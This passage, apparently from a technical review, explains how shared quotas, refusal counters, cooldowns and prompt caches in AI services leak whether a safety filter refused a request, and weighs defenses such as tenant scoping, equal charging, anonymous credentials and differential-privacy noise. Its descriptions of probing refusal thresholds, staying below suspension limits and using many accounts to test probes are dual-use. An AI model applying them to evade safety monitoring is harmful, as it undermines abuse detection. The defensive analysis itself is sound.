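One of the researchers' two repairs, the *origin check*, marks a rejection caused by a tenant's own request limit so that the failure-handling code doesn't change the deployment's records. Tenants can't forge the mark because it exists only inside the gateway's software. When the researchers repeated the test with the named deployments, the other tenant stayed on its main deployment.

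The origin check doesn't help when the error really comes from an overloaded deployment, so the researchers used *tenant scoping* for this case. When a deployment returns a 429 error, LiteLLM now writes a cooldown record only for the tenant whose request triggered it. Other errors, such as a crash, still produce a shared record. Before each request, LiteLLM checks the tenant's record and the shared one, and skips the deployment if either is active.

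In five paired runs, unmodified LiteLLM sent 54 of the affected tenant's 60 requests to a fallback after the deployments had recovered. The version with tenant scoping sent none, and still made the tenant that caused the overload wait. Shortening everyone's cooldown from 12 seconds to one also restored the affected tenant's service, but it released the overloading tenant too and doubled the requests reaching the deployments during the overload, from 10 to 20.

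Tenant scoping lets more requests reach overloaded deployments when many tenants meet the same overload. In a test, 64 tenants each sent four requests to deployments that were rejecting everything. With the shared record, a median of 15 of the 256 requests reached the deployments, because the first few failures stopped later requests from every tenant. With tenant scoping, 209 did, because each tenant's requests were stopped only after its own failures. Once the deployments recovered, a tenant that had been idle got answers to all 40 of its requests under tenant scoping, compared with none under the shared record.

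The extra records took only 368 kilobytes of memory for 1,024 tenants and two deployments. With 16 tenants and no faults, the median response time rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds, which few users of a language model would notice. Immediately after recovery from crashes affecting four tenants, the scoped version answered only 13 of 40 requests, while the original answered 35. Both versions share records of crashes, and the difference remains unexplained.

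Tenant scoping also depends on identifying tenants correctly. The modified gateway identifies a tenant by the name registered for the key or, if there isn't one, by the user's ID. Tenants with neither share a default record, so they can still affect one another.

These experiments measured interference, meaning whether one tenant could change the service another received, but did not test whether either could infer a secret. They used simulated deployments and models the researchers ran themselves, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in commercial systems. The researchers found a similar problem in another gateway, Kong, but only after turning on a type of health check that is off by default.

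Interference can still carry information. If Ben's team is sent to a fallback when its own traffic is light, he can infer that another tenant may have hit a limit. If the gateway also started a cooldown after a safety refusal, he might learn about other tenants' refusals the same way. An origin check could prevent this, because a refusal isn't evidence that the deployment is broken.

### Charging every outcome alike

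A service can still protect people who have to share a counter by deducting the same credit for every request, whatever the outcome. The simplest method is to deduct a fixed amount before the filter runs and never refund it. The counter then doesn't depend on the filter's decision, a property called noninterference, so watching the counter gives an observer no advantage in guessing that decision.

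A request limit can work this way at almost no cost, and Anthropic's now does. A token limit is harder, because the service has to choose the deduction before it knows how long the reply will be. Suppose it deducts 1,000 tokens for every request, but the average request uses only 300. The other 700 are wasted, which is 70% of the allowance. A limit of one million tokens a minute then allows 1,000 requests instead of about 3,333. If m is the average use and R is the fixed deduction, the wasted share is

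1 − m/R.

The service also has to stop every request at 1,000 tokens. If it let some run longer and deducted the extra, the count would again depend on the reply.

Offering more than one deduction size reduces the waste. Suppose three-quarters of requests need at most 250 tokens and use 150 on average, while the rest need up to 1,000 and use 750 on average. The average use is still 300. If the sender chooses a size in advance, the average deduction falls from 1,000 to 437.5 tokens, and the waste falls from 70% to about 31%. The deduction now reveals the size the sender chose, but not whether the filter refused the request. OpenAI's quota already works much like this.

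A provider can keep its computers busy despite the wasted allowance by raising the limit. If it knows the average request uses 300 tokens, it can raise the limit to 3.33 million and still expect customers to use about a million. If the requests are independent and their lengths have a standard deviation of 300, the total for 3,333 requests will usually stay within about 5% of a million. The risk is that many users ask for long replies at the same time, perhaps deliberately, and use more than three times the expected amount.

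The service should deduct the fixed amount after it checks Ben's personal limit, as in the Linux repair, but before it runs the safety filter.

Requests that exceed the rate limit are a reasonable exception to equal charging. A 429 error depends on how much quota is left, which people who share the quota can often find out anyway, and charging for it can lock out honest users. Some of the simulated deployments in *Cooldown Landmines* counted every request, including rejected ones, and accepted a new one only if fewer than four had arrived in the previous two seconds. A program that retried every 0.4 seconds would lock itself out for as long as it kept trying.

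Equal charging protects only the records the service applies it to. In *KeyPooling*, a study of services that pass requests on to AI providers, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) concluded that complete isolation between customers also requires equal billing, timing, errors, routes and quotas. For instance, to hide the retries that Anthropic's fallback makes after refusals, the service would have to deduct every request from both models' quotas. The second quota would then need to be as large as the first, even if only one request in a thousand reached the second model.

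The difficulty with bills is fairness. If the filter refuses one request in a thousand, charging the average price for each refusal adds only about 0.1% to the total bill, but the customers who pay it get nothing in return, and many of them will have asked for something harmless. The service would also need a flat price for each size of request to make accepted requests indistinguishable from one another, so customers with short replies would subsidise those with long ones.

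A refusal counter can't charge every outcome alike, because it would then count all requests and could no longer single out users whose requests the filter keeps refusing. Defenders can give each user a separate refusal counter, but if they pool refusals across users, they have to protect the count another way.

No public study seems to have tested equal charging on a deployed AI service. The argument for it is arithmetical, and the main practical uncertainty is whether a provider can find and equalise every record that a refusal changes.

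### When an intermediary merges its customers

Separate counters at an AI provider protect only customers the provider can tell apart. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single API and by default sends its customers' requests through its own accounts with those companies. A provider may then treat thousands of unrelated OpenRouter customers as one.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether accounts shared prompt caches, which providers normally keep separate for each account or organisation. He sent long random texts from one account, then sent texts with the same first 95% from another. If the provider reported that it had reused stored text, or answered noticeably faster, the two accounts were sharing a cache.

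Fahey detected no sharing when accounts connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. When the same requests went through OpenRouter's accounts, Fahey detected sharing at all three. Every Groq sample that reported a count of stored tokens showed sharing, but only 4.8% of OpenAI requests did. The sharing disappeared when each customer gave OpenRouter their own key for the provider. Fahey tested only one model from each provider, in late 2025.

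Sun and colleagues found the same contrast on one OpenRouter route in 2026. Requests sent through OpenRouter's own account shared a cache in all five trials, while requests sent with customers' own keys did not share one in any trial. The researchers also examined 28 of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter and found sharing on 12, which carried about a third of the traffic to all 28. Another 11 gave inconclusive results and four went untested, so the true share could be higher.

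None of the five open-source gateways tested, including LiteLLM, gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. Three chose a new credential for every request, which can spread one customer's text across the caches of several accounts. Adding more accounts to such a gateway may therefore expose each customer to more of the other customers.

A large reseller can't easily solve this by giving every customer a separate account. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers buy extra organisations for themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace, but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. OpenRouter reports ten million users, so many of them have to share a cache.

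Neither study tested rate limits or refusals, but a reseller's customers are likely to share those too, and quotas can be shared more widely than caches. For example, two customers in different Anthropic workspaces could have separate caches and still draw on the same organisation's quota. A penalty applied to the whole organisation could also affect all of the reseller's customers.

The reseller can keep its own counter for each customer and reject excess requests before they reach the provider. If the customers' limits add up to no more than the provider's limit, one customer can't use up another's share. But the reseller then wastes capacity in the same way as the company with 50 separate limits. Most resellers will probably sell more capacity than they have and accept that customers can sometimes affect one another.

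For caches, a reseller can label each request to show the provider which customer's stored text to use. Sun and colleagues found that the reseller must create the label itself from the customer's verified identity, using a secret key. When customers chose their own labels, one could copy another's and share that customer's cache again. Every later step must also preserve the label. In a test with two gateways in a row, the inner one replaced the outer one's label with its own, and the customers ended up sharing a cache. Providers don't guarantee that these labels keep customers apart, and the study describes no equivalent for quotas.

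Separating caches can also use up a reseller's quota faster, because cached text doesn't count towards Anthropic's input limit and customers with separate caches reuse less of it. Sun and colleagues estimated that complete separation would raise the cost of input to 2.3 to 3.1 times the original. Sharing only the instructions that are already public, and separating everything after them, raised it by about 2%.

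A company's own gateway has fewer users and can identify them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one that links each request to a particular employee or registered application and can use a separate provider credential for each user. Such a gateway can limit each user individually before requests reach the provider. But if all the credentials belong to one organisation, its employees still share that organisation's quota.

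### Limiting users without identifying them

A provider that can tell every user apart can also track everything each one does. *Anonymous rate-limit credentials* are meant to avoid this by letting users prove they are within their limit without revealing who they are. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) recommends them for websites that receive requests from AI agents. Blocking a whole AI platform because of one attacker also blocks the platform's honest users, but identifying each user would damage their privacy.

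The existing system Privacy Pass works like a book of tickets. Ann's device creates a random number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised version. Her device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. She can spend this ticket once, and nobody can link it to when she received it. If the issuer gives each person 100 tickets an hour, nobody can make more than 100 requests with them.

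*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system that issues one credential instead of many tickets. The service checks Ann's identity once, when she registers. It also runs a small program inside a protected part of its processor, which is designed to hide the program's data even from the service's own staff. The program gives Ann a long secret number u, with a code that proves the number is genuine.

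For each request, Ann's device encrypts u, its code, the current time window t and a counter value c, which must be a whole number from 0 to K − 1. Only the protected program can decrypt them. It checks that the code is valid, the window is current and c is in the permitted range, then computes

h = Hash(t, c, u).

The program passes h to the rest of the service, which rejects the request if it has already received the same h in that window. Ann has only K values of c, and reusing one produces the same h, so she can make at most K requests in each window. In the prototype, K was 100 and each window lasted a minute. Different values of c produce hashes that look unrelated, so the service can't identify which requests came from Ann.

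This design would also prevent the leaks between colleagues described earlier. Ann's device keeps her count, so Ben has no shared number to watch. The service records h before it handles the request, so a refused request uses up one value just as an accepted one does. If someone blocks the request on its way to the service, Ann has to use another value to resend it.

Akama and colleagues reported that the service needed about 72 microseconds to check a request, compared with 2.03 milliseconds using Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a proposed internet standard that uses a mathematical proof instead of protected hardware. This difference matters to a website facing a flood of connections, but much less to an AI service, where a reply can take several seconds. ARC may therefore be the better choice for a service whose users don't want to trust the hardware. Akama and colleagues excluded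 physical attacks on the processor and some kinds of timing attack from their guarantee.

These systems can't stop a Sybil attack on their own. Akama and colleagues assume that the identity check at registration prevents anyone from registering twice. Someone who gets past the check ten times can make ten times the per-user limit of requests in each window, and the service can't tell that the requests come from the same person.

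Anonymity also makes abuse harder to investigate. If the safety filter refuses 50 requests in a minute, a service using STAR can't tell whether one person sent all 50 or 50 people sent one each. It therefore can't keep a refusal counter for a sender, warn them or suspend their account. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes using anonymous credentials to limit automated visitors to websites. An April version of the paper acknowledges that the system does not support lists of blocked users or audits of a visitor's behaviour.

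An AI service could still look for suspicious patterns in what people send, as TwinGate does. The wording of a prompt may also identify its author. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines whether a provider could match anonymous prompts to users whose writing it already knows. If it could, the credential would protect Ann's account details but would not make her requests anonymous.

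Some anonymous credentials give the service a little more control. A Privacy Pass ticket stays valid until the issuer changes its signing key, so a website that detects an attack can't cancel the attacker's remaining tickets. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), another proposed standard, the service issues a new credential with an updated balance after each request, without learning whose it is. Cloudflare says this exchange can support a variety of security policies, and Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* describes the tokens as revocable by the service.

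An AI service might therefore reduce the balance further after a refusal, which would slow down a persistent prober without identifying them. But ACT users have to wait for each new credential before sending another request, which would be inconvenient for a program that sends many at once. The extra deduction would also reveal the refusal to the sender, even if the reply had hidden it.

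## Adding noise and randomising thresholds

A service that can't separate its users or deduct the same amount of quota for every outcome can make its counters less informative by adding random noise to them. A hidden event then shifts the probabilities of what an observer sees, instead of changing the reading by an exact amount. The protection depends on the noise's distribution and on how often the service redraws it.

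### Fixed and changing limits

Suppose a service allows an account somewhere between 90 and 110 requests an hour but doesn't reveal the exact limit. If it picks the limit once and keeps it, Ann can learn it in a quiet hour by sending requests until the service rejects one. Say the limit is 97. In any later hour when a single hidden event may have used a credit, she will get 97 requests through if the event didn't happen and 96 if it did, so her advantage is one, and keeping the limit secret has only delayed her by an hour.

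The service could instead draw a new limit every hour, with each of the 21 whole numbers from 90 to 110 equally likely. Ann then gets 90 to 110 requests through if the hidden event used no credit, and 89 to 109 if it used one. The 20 values from 90 to 109 are equally likely in both cases, so a single reading gives her an advantage of only 1/21, or about 0.05.

The two extreme readings are conclusive, though, since 110 rules the event out and 89 proves that it happened. Whether or not the event happened, each hour has a 1 in 21 chance of giving Ann a conclusive reading. The chance that she is still waiting for one after n hours is (20/21)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 62. As before, this works only if the hidden event has the same outcome every time.

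If Ann averaged her readings, she would need about 400 to reach an advantage of 0.9, compared with 48 if she watches for the extremes. The figure of 400 comes from the formula used earlier for a busy account, with the limit's standard deviation of √((21² − 1)/12), or about 6.1. A defender who tested the scheme only against averaging would therefore overestimate the number of readings an attacker needs by a factor of about eight.

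A wider range helps only in proportion, since doubling it roughly doubles the number of hours. As with Linux's random limits, it doesn't help against a large enough event, here one that uses 21 credits.

Drawing a new random limit each hour also fails if Ann can read the counter twice in that hour. If the response headers show how many requests remain, she can subtract the reading after the event from the one before it, and the unknown limit cancels out.

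Changing thresholds also make it risky for users to stop just short of a penalty. If the service draws each day's threshold at random from the numbers three to seven, instead of always suspending an account at its fifth refusal, four refusals lead to a suspension on two days in five, and an account that collects four every day has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten days. The drawback is that an honest user with three mistaken refusals in a day would have a one in five chance of being suspended.

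### Laplace noise and differential privacy

To avoid conclusive readings, the noise must leave every reading possible under both outcomes. The usual choice is the *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially in both directions without ever reaching zero. Its density at z is

(1/2b) e^(−|z|/b),

where the scale b sets how widely the noise spreads. If b is 1/ε and the hidden event changes the count by one, the event changes the probability of any reading by a factor of at most e^ε.

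This is the guarantee that *differential privacy* requires. To apply it to a counter, call two histories *neighbouring* if they are identical except for the outcome of one request. Let M be the rule, noise included, that turns a history into what observers see. M is ε-differentially private if, for any neighbouring histories h and h′ and any set S of possible observations,

P(M(h) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(h′) ∈ S).

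In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010), Dwork, Naor and colleagues call this protection event-level privacy because it hides a single event in a longer history. They tend to think of ε as 0.01 or 0.1, or sometimes about 0.7 or 1.1.

The definition puts a ceiling on the observer's advantage. Let p be the true-positive rate of Ann's guesses and q her false-positive rate. Her guess depends only on what she observes, so p ≤ e^ε q. The same rule applied to the guess "not refused" gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p). Adding the two inequalities and writing A for the advantage p − q gives

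1 + A ≤ e^ε(1 − A),

and therefore

A ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

The ceiling is about 0.05 when ε is 0.1 and 0.46 when ε is 1. When ε is 10 it is 0.9999, which is hardly a restriction. The ceiling holds even if Ann knows the outcome of every other request on the account, so the protection doesn't depend on other people's traffic.

With ε at 0.1, Laplace noise has a scale of 10, and a single reading gives Ann an advantage of 0.049, almost the same as she got from the limit between 90 and 110. But even with the best method of combining her readings, she needs about 1,100 of them to reach an advantage of 0.9, compared with 48 for that limit. This is partly because the Laplace noise is wider, with a standard deviation of 14.1. She would need 112 readings against a limit drawn evenly from 49 values, which has the same standard deviation.

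The guarantee can fail in software because computers round numbers, and careless rounding can leave some readings possible under only one of two neighbouring histories.

### How the losses add up

Ann learns a little more from each reading with fresh noise, and the values of ε add up. Ten readings at ε = 0.1 can therefore amount to ε = 1, which raises the upper limit on her advantage from 0.05 to 0.46. That limit is a worst case, and her best guess has an advantage of about 0.12 if the ten readings are all of the same count with independent Laplace noise. A defender who can't predict what else an observer will read should still plan for the total ε.

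A service can avoid this drawback by publishing each noisy number once and showing everybody that same number until the next update, so Ann learns nothing by asking again. The hourly limit was different because its noise stayed the same while the underlying count changed.

The guarantee also weakens from ε to mε when two histories differ in the outcomes of m requests. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Ann wants to know whether the filter refused all of Ben's last ten requests or none of them. The ceiling on her advantage is again 0.46, and for a hundred requests it is 0.9999. Event-level privacy can hide a single refusal but not a long pattern of them, so it gives little protection to a security researcher whose legitimate work the filter refuses every day.

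Dwork and colleagues also define user-level privacy, which hides everything that one person did. A service could provide it by capping each person's effect on the count at m and adding noise of scale m/ε. Linux's second fix of 2016 similarly combined a separate limit with a random one.

The same arithmetic applies to people probing the filter. Someone who repeats a hidden probe a thousand times creates a thousand events, so noise only slows them down. To stop them, the service has to cap the number of attempts.

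If one outcome can change the count by *a* credits, the noise must have a scale of *a*/ε. On a token quota where a refusal can save 1,000 output tokens, ε = 0.1 requires noise with a scale of 10,000 tokens. A service therefore needs less noise if it first makes the charges as equal as possible and uses noise only for the remaining difference.

People's reactions to refusals can also weaken the guarantee. Neighbouring histories differ in only one outcome, but someone who gets a refusal often rephrases the request and tries again. If Ben's first refusal leads to two more, the real history differs from the one in which he was never refused in at least three outcomes.

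### Reporting only when a count crosses a threshold

A refusal counter only has to report when its count is high enough for a penalty. A textbook algorithm called *AboveThreshold* does this with much less loss of privacy than publishing the count. It works for any count that a single outcome can change by at most one.

1. Take the public threshold T, add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, and keep the result secret.
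2. At each check, take the current count and add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε.
3. If the noisy count is below the secret threshold, report "below" and wait for the next check.
4. Otherwise, report "above" and stop.

The whole run is ε-differentially private, however many times it reports "below". Suppose that one extra refusal raises every later count by one. If the secret threshold had also been one higher, every "below" report would have come out the same. The noise makes that higher threshold less likely by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and this factor applies only once for all the "below" reports together. For the final "above" report, the noise added at that check may also have to change by two, because the threshold and the count can each have moved by one. At a scale of 4/ε, this changes the probability by at most another factor of e^(ε/2), and the two factors multiply to e^ε.

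An extra refusal can raise a refusal counter's later counts but never lower them, so the two movements partly cancel. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that noise of scale 2/ε at each check is enough in this case.

A random threshold isn't enough unless each check also adds noise. Without that noise, the count can cross an unchanged threshold only when the count itself changes. If a penalty began when Ben's request arrived, everyone on the account would know that the filter had refused it. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about a published estimate that changes only when the true value has moved far enough. A change at one step reveals what happened at that step unless the comparison is noisy.

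AboveThreshold suits refusal counters because an account may pass thousands of checks for every penalty. A thousand separate noisy readings at ε = 0.1 each could add up to a privacy loss of ε = 100, while a thousand "below" reports and one "above" from AboveThreshold have a total loss of 0.1. After each crossing, the service has to start a new run with new noise and a new privacy budget, so the total loss over ten penalties can be ten times as large. But if the count returns to zero after each penalty, a refusal contributes to only one run, and the loss for that refusal stays at ε. Small changes to the algorithm can break the privacy guarantee, and most published variants turned out not to be private.

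The method works badly when the threshold is small. Suppose a service suspends accounts at the fifth refusal and uses AboveThreshold with ε = 1 and the reduced noise. A user with no refusals has a 9% chance of being suspended at the first check and about an 88% chance within 100 checks. The risk grows because each check draws new noise, and one large draw is enough to trigger a suspension.

Noise can matter less when the shared count is larger. In the earlier example of a product with 5,000 honest users, the filter wrongly flagged about five requests a week, and a threshold of 50 almost never produced an accidental penalty. If the service checks the count every hour, accidental penalties still almost never occur with noise at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 they occur in more than 90% of weeks. Checking once a day reduces this to roughly 35%, but gives a real prober up to a day before anyone notices.

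### Publishing a running count

Customers often need to see a number, such as their remaining quota, as well as a warning when it runs out. A running count is harder to protect than a warning because one early event changes every later value. Adding fresh noise to each value would require a noise scale of n/ε to protect one event across n published values.

The service could instead add noise once to each request's contribution and publish the running sum. Each request then affects only one noisy number, but the sum includes the noise from every request, so after n requests the standard deviation of that noise is proportional to √n.

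Dwork and colleagues, and separately Chan, Shi and Song (2010) in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*, designed counters whose error grows much more slowly, in proportion to a power of log n. The basic method groups requests into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise to each block's total. For example, the running count after 13 requests is the sum of the noisy totals for requests 1 to 8, requests 9 to 12, and request 13. Each request falls into at most one block of each size, so it affects about log₂ n noisy totals. Any running count adds up at most about log₂ n of them.

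This table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the final count when ε is 1.

| Where the service adds noise | After 1,023 requests | After 1,048,575 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Each published count | 1,447 | About 1.48 million |
| Each request | 45 | 1,448 |
| Each block | 45 | 126 |

Blocks are far better than the simpler method over a million requests but no better over a thousand, so a quota that resets every minute would gain little from them unless the account was very busy.

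No other method can make the error grow more slowly than the block method does. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2010 that the error must grow with log n, but their counter's error grew faster than the minimum they proved. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that the largest error over the whole run must grow at least as fast as (log n)², or (log n)^1.5 if the guarantee may fail with a small probability δ. The block method achieves both rates.

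Dwork and colleagues also considered what happens if somebody seizes the counter's memory, for instance under a subpoena. Their counter starts from a random number instead of zero, so the stored total reveals little about any one event, even to someone who has read every published value. This protects against only one intrusion. For a counter to withstand k intrusions, its error must grow at least in proportion to √k.

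### Why the limit itself has to be noisy

Adding noise to the displayed count achieves little if the service still enforces the exact limit. On a quiet account, Ann can ignore the display and count how many requests succeed before the service rejects one, so her advantage is still one. A retry time calculated from the true level would also reveal the secret. Rounding has a similar weakness, because Ann can use her own requests to push the count to the boundary between two rounded values, where a single credit changes the display.

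The service must therefore use the noisy count to decide whether to accept a request, so it will sometimes accept requests after the real allowance has run out. That may be tolerable if the limit exists only to share capacity fairly, but not if the computers are full or the customer has set a strict spending cap.

Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google faced this problem with computer memory. Their platform analyses encrypted data from users' devices, and a table in its memory grows when it is full. A dishonest insider could submit fake records until the table was almost full, then watch whether the next person's record made it grow. If it did, that record contained something new. Using up all but the last credit of a quota before a hidden request arrives works the same way.

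They proposed a strict version of AboveThreshold that always stops when the true count reaches the limit. To make sure this rarely happens, it first lowers the secret threshold by

(4/ε) ln((1 + e^ε)/δ),

where δ is the small probability with which the guarantee may fail. With δ at 0.0001, this comes to about 42 credits when ε is 1 and about 398 when ε is 0.1. A customer with an allowance of 1,000 would lose 4% of it in the first case and 40% in the second, and the noise at each check would usually end the allowance sooner still. Google's researchers have put a related defence into their software, which pads messages to a random length, but they describe the version for memory only as a proposal.

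### What honest users pay

Random limits make a quota hard to plan around. With the limit drawn at random between 90 and 110, a customer who sends exactly 95 requests every hour would exceed it in 24% of hours. They would have to stay at 90 to avoid errors altogether. Developers would also find it harder to tell a fault in their own software from a randomly low limit, and support staff couldn't explain an individual rejection without revealing the noise.

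False lockouts are worse than rejected requests because a suspension can last for days. A provider can reduce them by having a person review each case before the suspension takes effect, but reviewers would spend much of their time on accounts that were flagged only because of the random noise.

Noise can also let a prober go undetected. Suppose the weekly threshold is 50 flags, ε is 0.1, and a prober collects 60 refusals between two checks. With the reduced noise, the next check would miss them 38% of the time, and it would still miss them 9% of the time if they had collected 100. Later checks would probably catch them, but they might already have learned enough by then.

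Bills are poorly suited to added noise because customers expect each invoice to match their use, even if the errors might average out over a year. A company would struggle to justify charging customers for requests that nobody made.

These drawbacks matter least for a large pooled count, where an error of a few dozen changes little. They are hardest to justify for an individual's refusal counter, because the numbers are small and keeping a separate counter for each person already hides them from everyone else.

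### How far anyone has tested this

No one seems to have published a test of a noisy quota or refusal counter on a deployed AI service. The closest practical work is on other shared systems.

In *Private resource allocators and their applications*, Angel, Kannan and Ratliff (2020) designed ways to allocate resources such as bandwidth and processors without revealing to one client whether others had received any. They were responding to attacks on anonymous messaging systems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that an attacker who controls some of a person's contacts can call that person repeatedly and learn from the results whether they are busy with somebody else. One of the 2020 designs adds a random number of dummy requests, so that clients can't tell whether they are competing with real requests or dummy ones. An AI service could add dummy requests to a quota too, but each one would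 use up a credit that a customer might have wanted.

Differential privacy can also work against side channels in running software. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) built *NetShaper*, which applies it to the sizes and timing of network packets, and tested it with video streaming and a web service. Operators choose how much extra bandwidth and delay to accept for more privacy.

*Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an AI quota, a simulation of a battery-powered system that chooses which AI model answers each request. A request that uses a lot of energy leaves less for later ones, so users could learn about earlier requests from the models they are given.

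They used *joint differential privacy*, which limits what other people can learn about Ben's request from their own results. Ben's own result can still depend fully on his request. This method limits the leak between colleagues, but it does not hide a filter's decision from the person probing it.

Their best method tracks energy use with noisy blocks and keeps a reserve so that the noise doesn't cause it to exceed the energy budget. Its average score was 0.879, against 0.914 for a similar method without privacy, and its worst-case score was 0.834, against 0.867. No method in the comparison exceeded the budget. But these results use ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, and the privacy guarantee at those values would allow an observer to be almost certain of another user's request.

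Stricter settings reduced performance, and part of that loss is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues proved that with δ at 0.01 and ε at 1, no method can guarantee more than about 73% of the best possible total for every sequence of requests. With ε at 0.1, the limit is 53%.

Anonymous credentials avoid this loss because they keep each user's count exact. Akama and colleagues intend their rate limiter for uses that include AI services handling sensitive topics such as personal health.

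## Delaying or withholding the signal, and the limit on hiding it

A service can also leave its counters unchanged and alter only what customers see of them, or when. This is easier than separating users or redesigning the charges, and it can slow a prober. But it rarely closes the leak, because a counter still affects everyone who shares it.

### Coarser headers and vaguer errors

Anthropic rounds the number of remaining tokens to the nearest thousand, which has little effect on honest developers. On a limit of 40,000 tokens a minute, a program need only keep 500 tokens in reserve to allow for the rounding.

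The header that gives the time when the bucket will be full may undo this protection, though. If the bucket regains r credits a second, then

missing credit = r × time until full.

If the limit of 40,000 tokens a minute runs as a single bucket, the bucket refills at about 667 tokens a second. A reset time accurate to the second then narrows the number of missing tokens to a range of about 667, while the rounded remaining quota leaves a range of 1,000. At 2,000,000 tokens a minute, the bucket refills at about 33,000 tokens a second, so the reset time would have to include fractions of a second to reveal more than the rounded quota does. Anthropic doesn't state how precise the reset time is. A service that rounds the remaining quota should calculate the reset time from the rounded number.

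The draft standard by Polli and colleagues would let a service send quota headers only when the quota is nearly exhausted. Most replies would then reveal nothing, but the header's first appearance would show that usage had crossed a threshold, and a single credit could determine whether it had. The draft also includes an optional field for the quota used by the current request. This would let developers plan their own usage without seeing what colleagues had used, but it would reveal a hidden refusal to the sender if refusals used a different amount of quota from other requests.

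Without rate-limit headers, honest developers would find the limit only by exceeding it. Their programs would waste requests on errors and retries, or run well below the limit to be safe.

A service can also make its error messages vaguer. Anthropic's 429 errors identify which limit the customer exceeded, and the draft standard proposes separate error types for an exceeded quota, reduced capacity and "abnormal usage". Everyone on a shared quota would learn from the last type that the service had noticed a suspicious pattern. If the service sent the same plain 429 in every case, people could still learn something about the cause from how long the errors lasted, because a per-minute limit clears within a minute and a monthly cap may not clear for weeks. Other details would also have to match. Anthropic's spending-cap error never has a retry-after header, so the missing header could identify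 the error even if the message were generic.

Developers need to tell these errors apart because they call for different responses. A program that hits a per-minute limit should wait and try again. Anthropic warns that retries after the monthly cap will fail until access resumes, so somebody has to request a higher limit. A developer who saw only a generic error might leave the program retrying for days.

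### Batched notices and delayed penalties

A service could send one weekly notice with the total number of flagged requests instead of a warning after each one. Colleagues would no longer know when the filter flagged a request, so it would be harder to guess who sent it. But if only Ben used the account that week, Ann can still work out from the notice that the filter flagged him.

A total can carry more information than a yes-or-no answer, which also limits how much batching slows a prober. In the earlier printer example, Ann needed ten tests to find a page limit between 1 and 1,024. Suppose she now learns only the total number of her documents refused each week. If she sends ten documents of different lengths, she can work out from the total which of eleven ranges contains the limit. Three weeks are enough, because three totals can distinguish 11³ = 1,331 possibilities. If she could send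 1,023 documents, she would need only one week. Batching therefore works much better if the service also caps the number of attempts.

If a software fault or an abusive end user causes a stream of flagged requests, an honest developer may not hear about it for a week, and a total alone won't help them find the source.

A service can also delay the penalty itself, for example by waiting a random time of up to a week before suspending an account. This hides which request was responsible, unless the account sent only one. If one flagged request is enough for a suspension, someone can send a single probe from a new account and wait to see whether the account is suspended. With a hundred accounts, they can test a hundred probes in the same week.

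The delay also gives abusive users more time. At Anthropic's limit of 4,000 requests a minute, a one-day wait allows up to 5.76 million further requests. The service should therefore delay only the account penalty, and its safety filter should still refuse dangerous requests immediately. An honest developer would struggle to work out what caused a delayed suspension, because they may have changed their software several times since the request that triggered it.

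These measures also seem untested on AI services' quotas and refusal counters, but researchers have studied the same problem much more closely in prompt caches.

### Why hiding a cache hit is hard

A prompt cache speeds up replies by storing a model's work on one prompt so that a later prompt with the same beginning can reuse it. *I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of two people who ask how to install different operating systems in otherwise identical words. With a shared cache, the model needs to process only the last word of the second request.

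Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their test closely resembled the one Fahey later used, but relied only on response times. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all users of at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

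Gu and colleagues suggested that providers could delay replies to cached prompts until they took as long as replies to uncached prompts. Users would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save computing time. In their November preprint *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) asked what happens to that saved time.

Suppose an office printer needs a minute to prepare a new document but no time for one it has printed recently. To hide the difference, it holds back each recent document for a minute. Ann sends a test document followed by ten one-page jobs. If someone has printed the test document recently, the printer can start the other jobs immediately, and all ten come out a minute earlier than they otherwise would. Ann can therefore tell from those jobs that the test document was printed recently, even though the printer held it back.

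The software that runs language models behaves similarly. It processes up to a fixed number of tokens in each step, starting each step as soon as the last one ends. When it finds part of a prompt in the cache, every request queued behind that prompt moves forward by the same amount. On an otherwise idle machine, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The steps can also magnify a small saving, much as a rate limit can with a difference of one credit. A cached text of only 16 tokens moved seven of the eight requests behind it forward by a whole step, or about 160 milliseconds.

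Complete hiding therefore has to cover more than one reply. Sun and Xiao compare two worlds. In the *hit world*, Ben has sent a certain text, so Ann's request for the same text finds it in the cache. In the *miss world*, Ben sent a different text of equal length, and everything else is unchanged. Noninterference requires everything Ann observes afterwards to have the same probabilities in both worlds. This includes:

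- when each part of every later reply arrives, and what it contains
- status codes, headers and reported token usage
- any rejections
- her bills

The requirement applies to all the accounts she controls together, within their combined rate limits. Let ε be the largest advantage any such observer can achieve. This is not the ε of differential privacy. Noninterference means ε is zero.

### What one test revealed

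Sun and Xiao measured the leak by placing short requests, called *listeners*, before and after a request for the text they were testing, and counting the steps the listeners took to finish. This count was a more reliable signal than response time because other tenants' traffic could lengthen each step without changing the number of steps.

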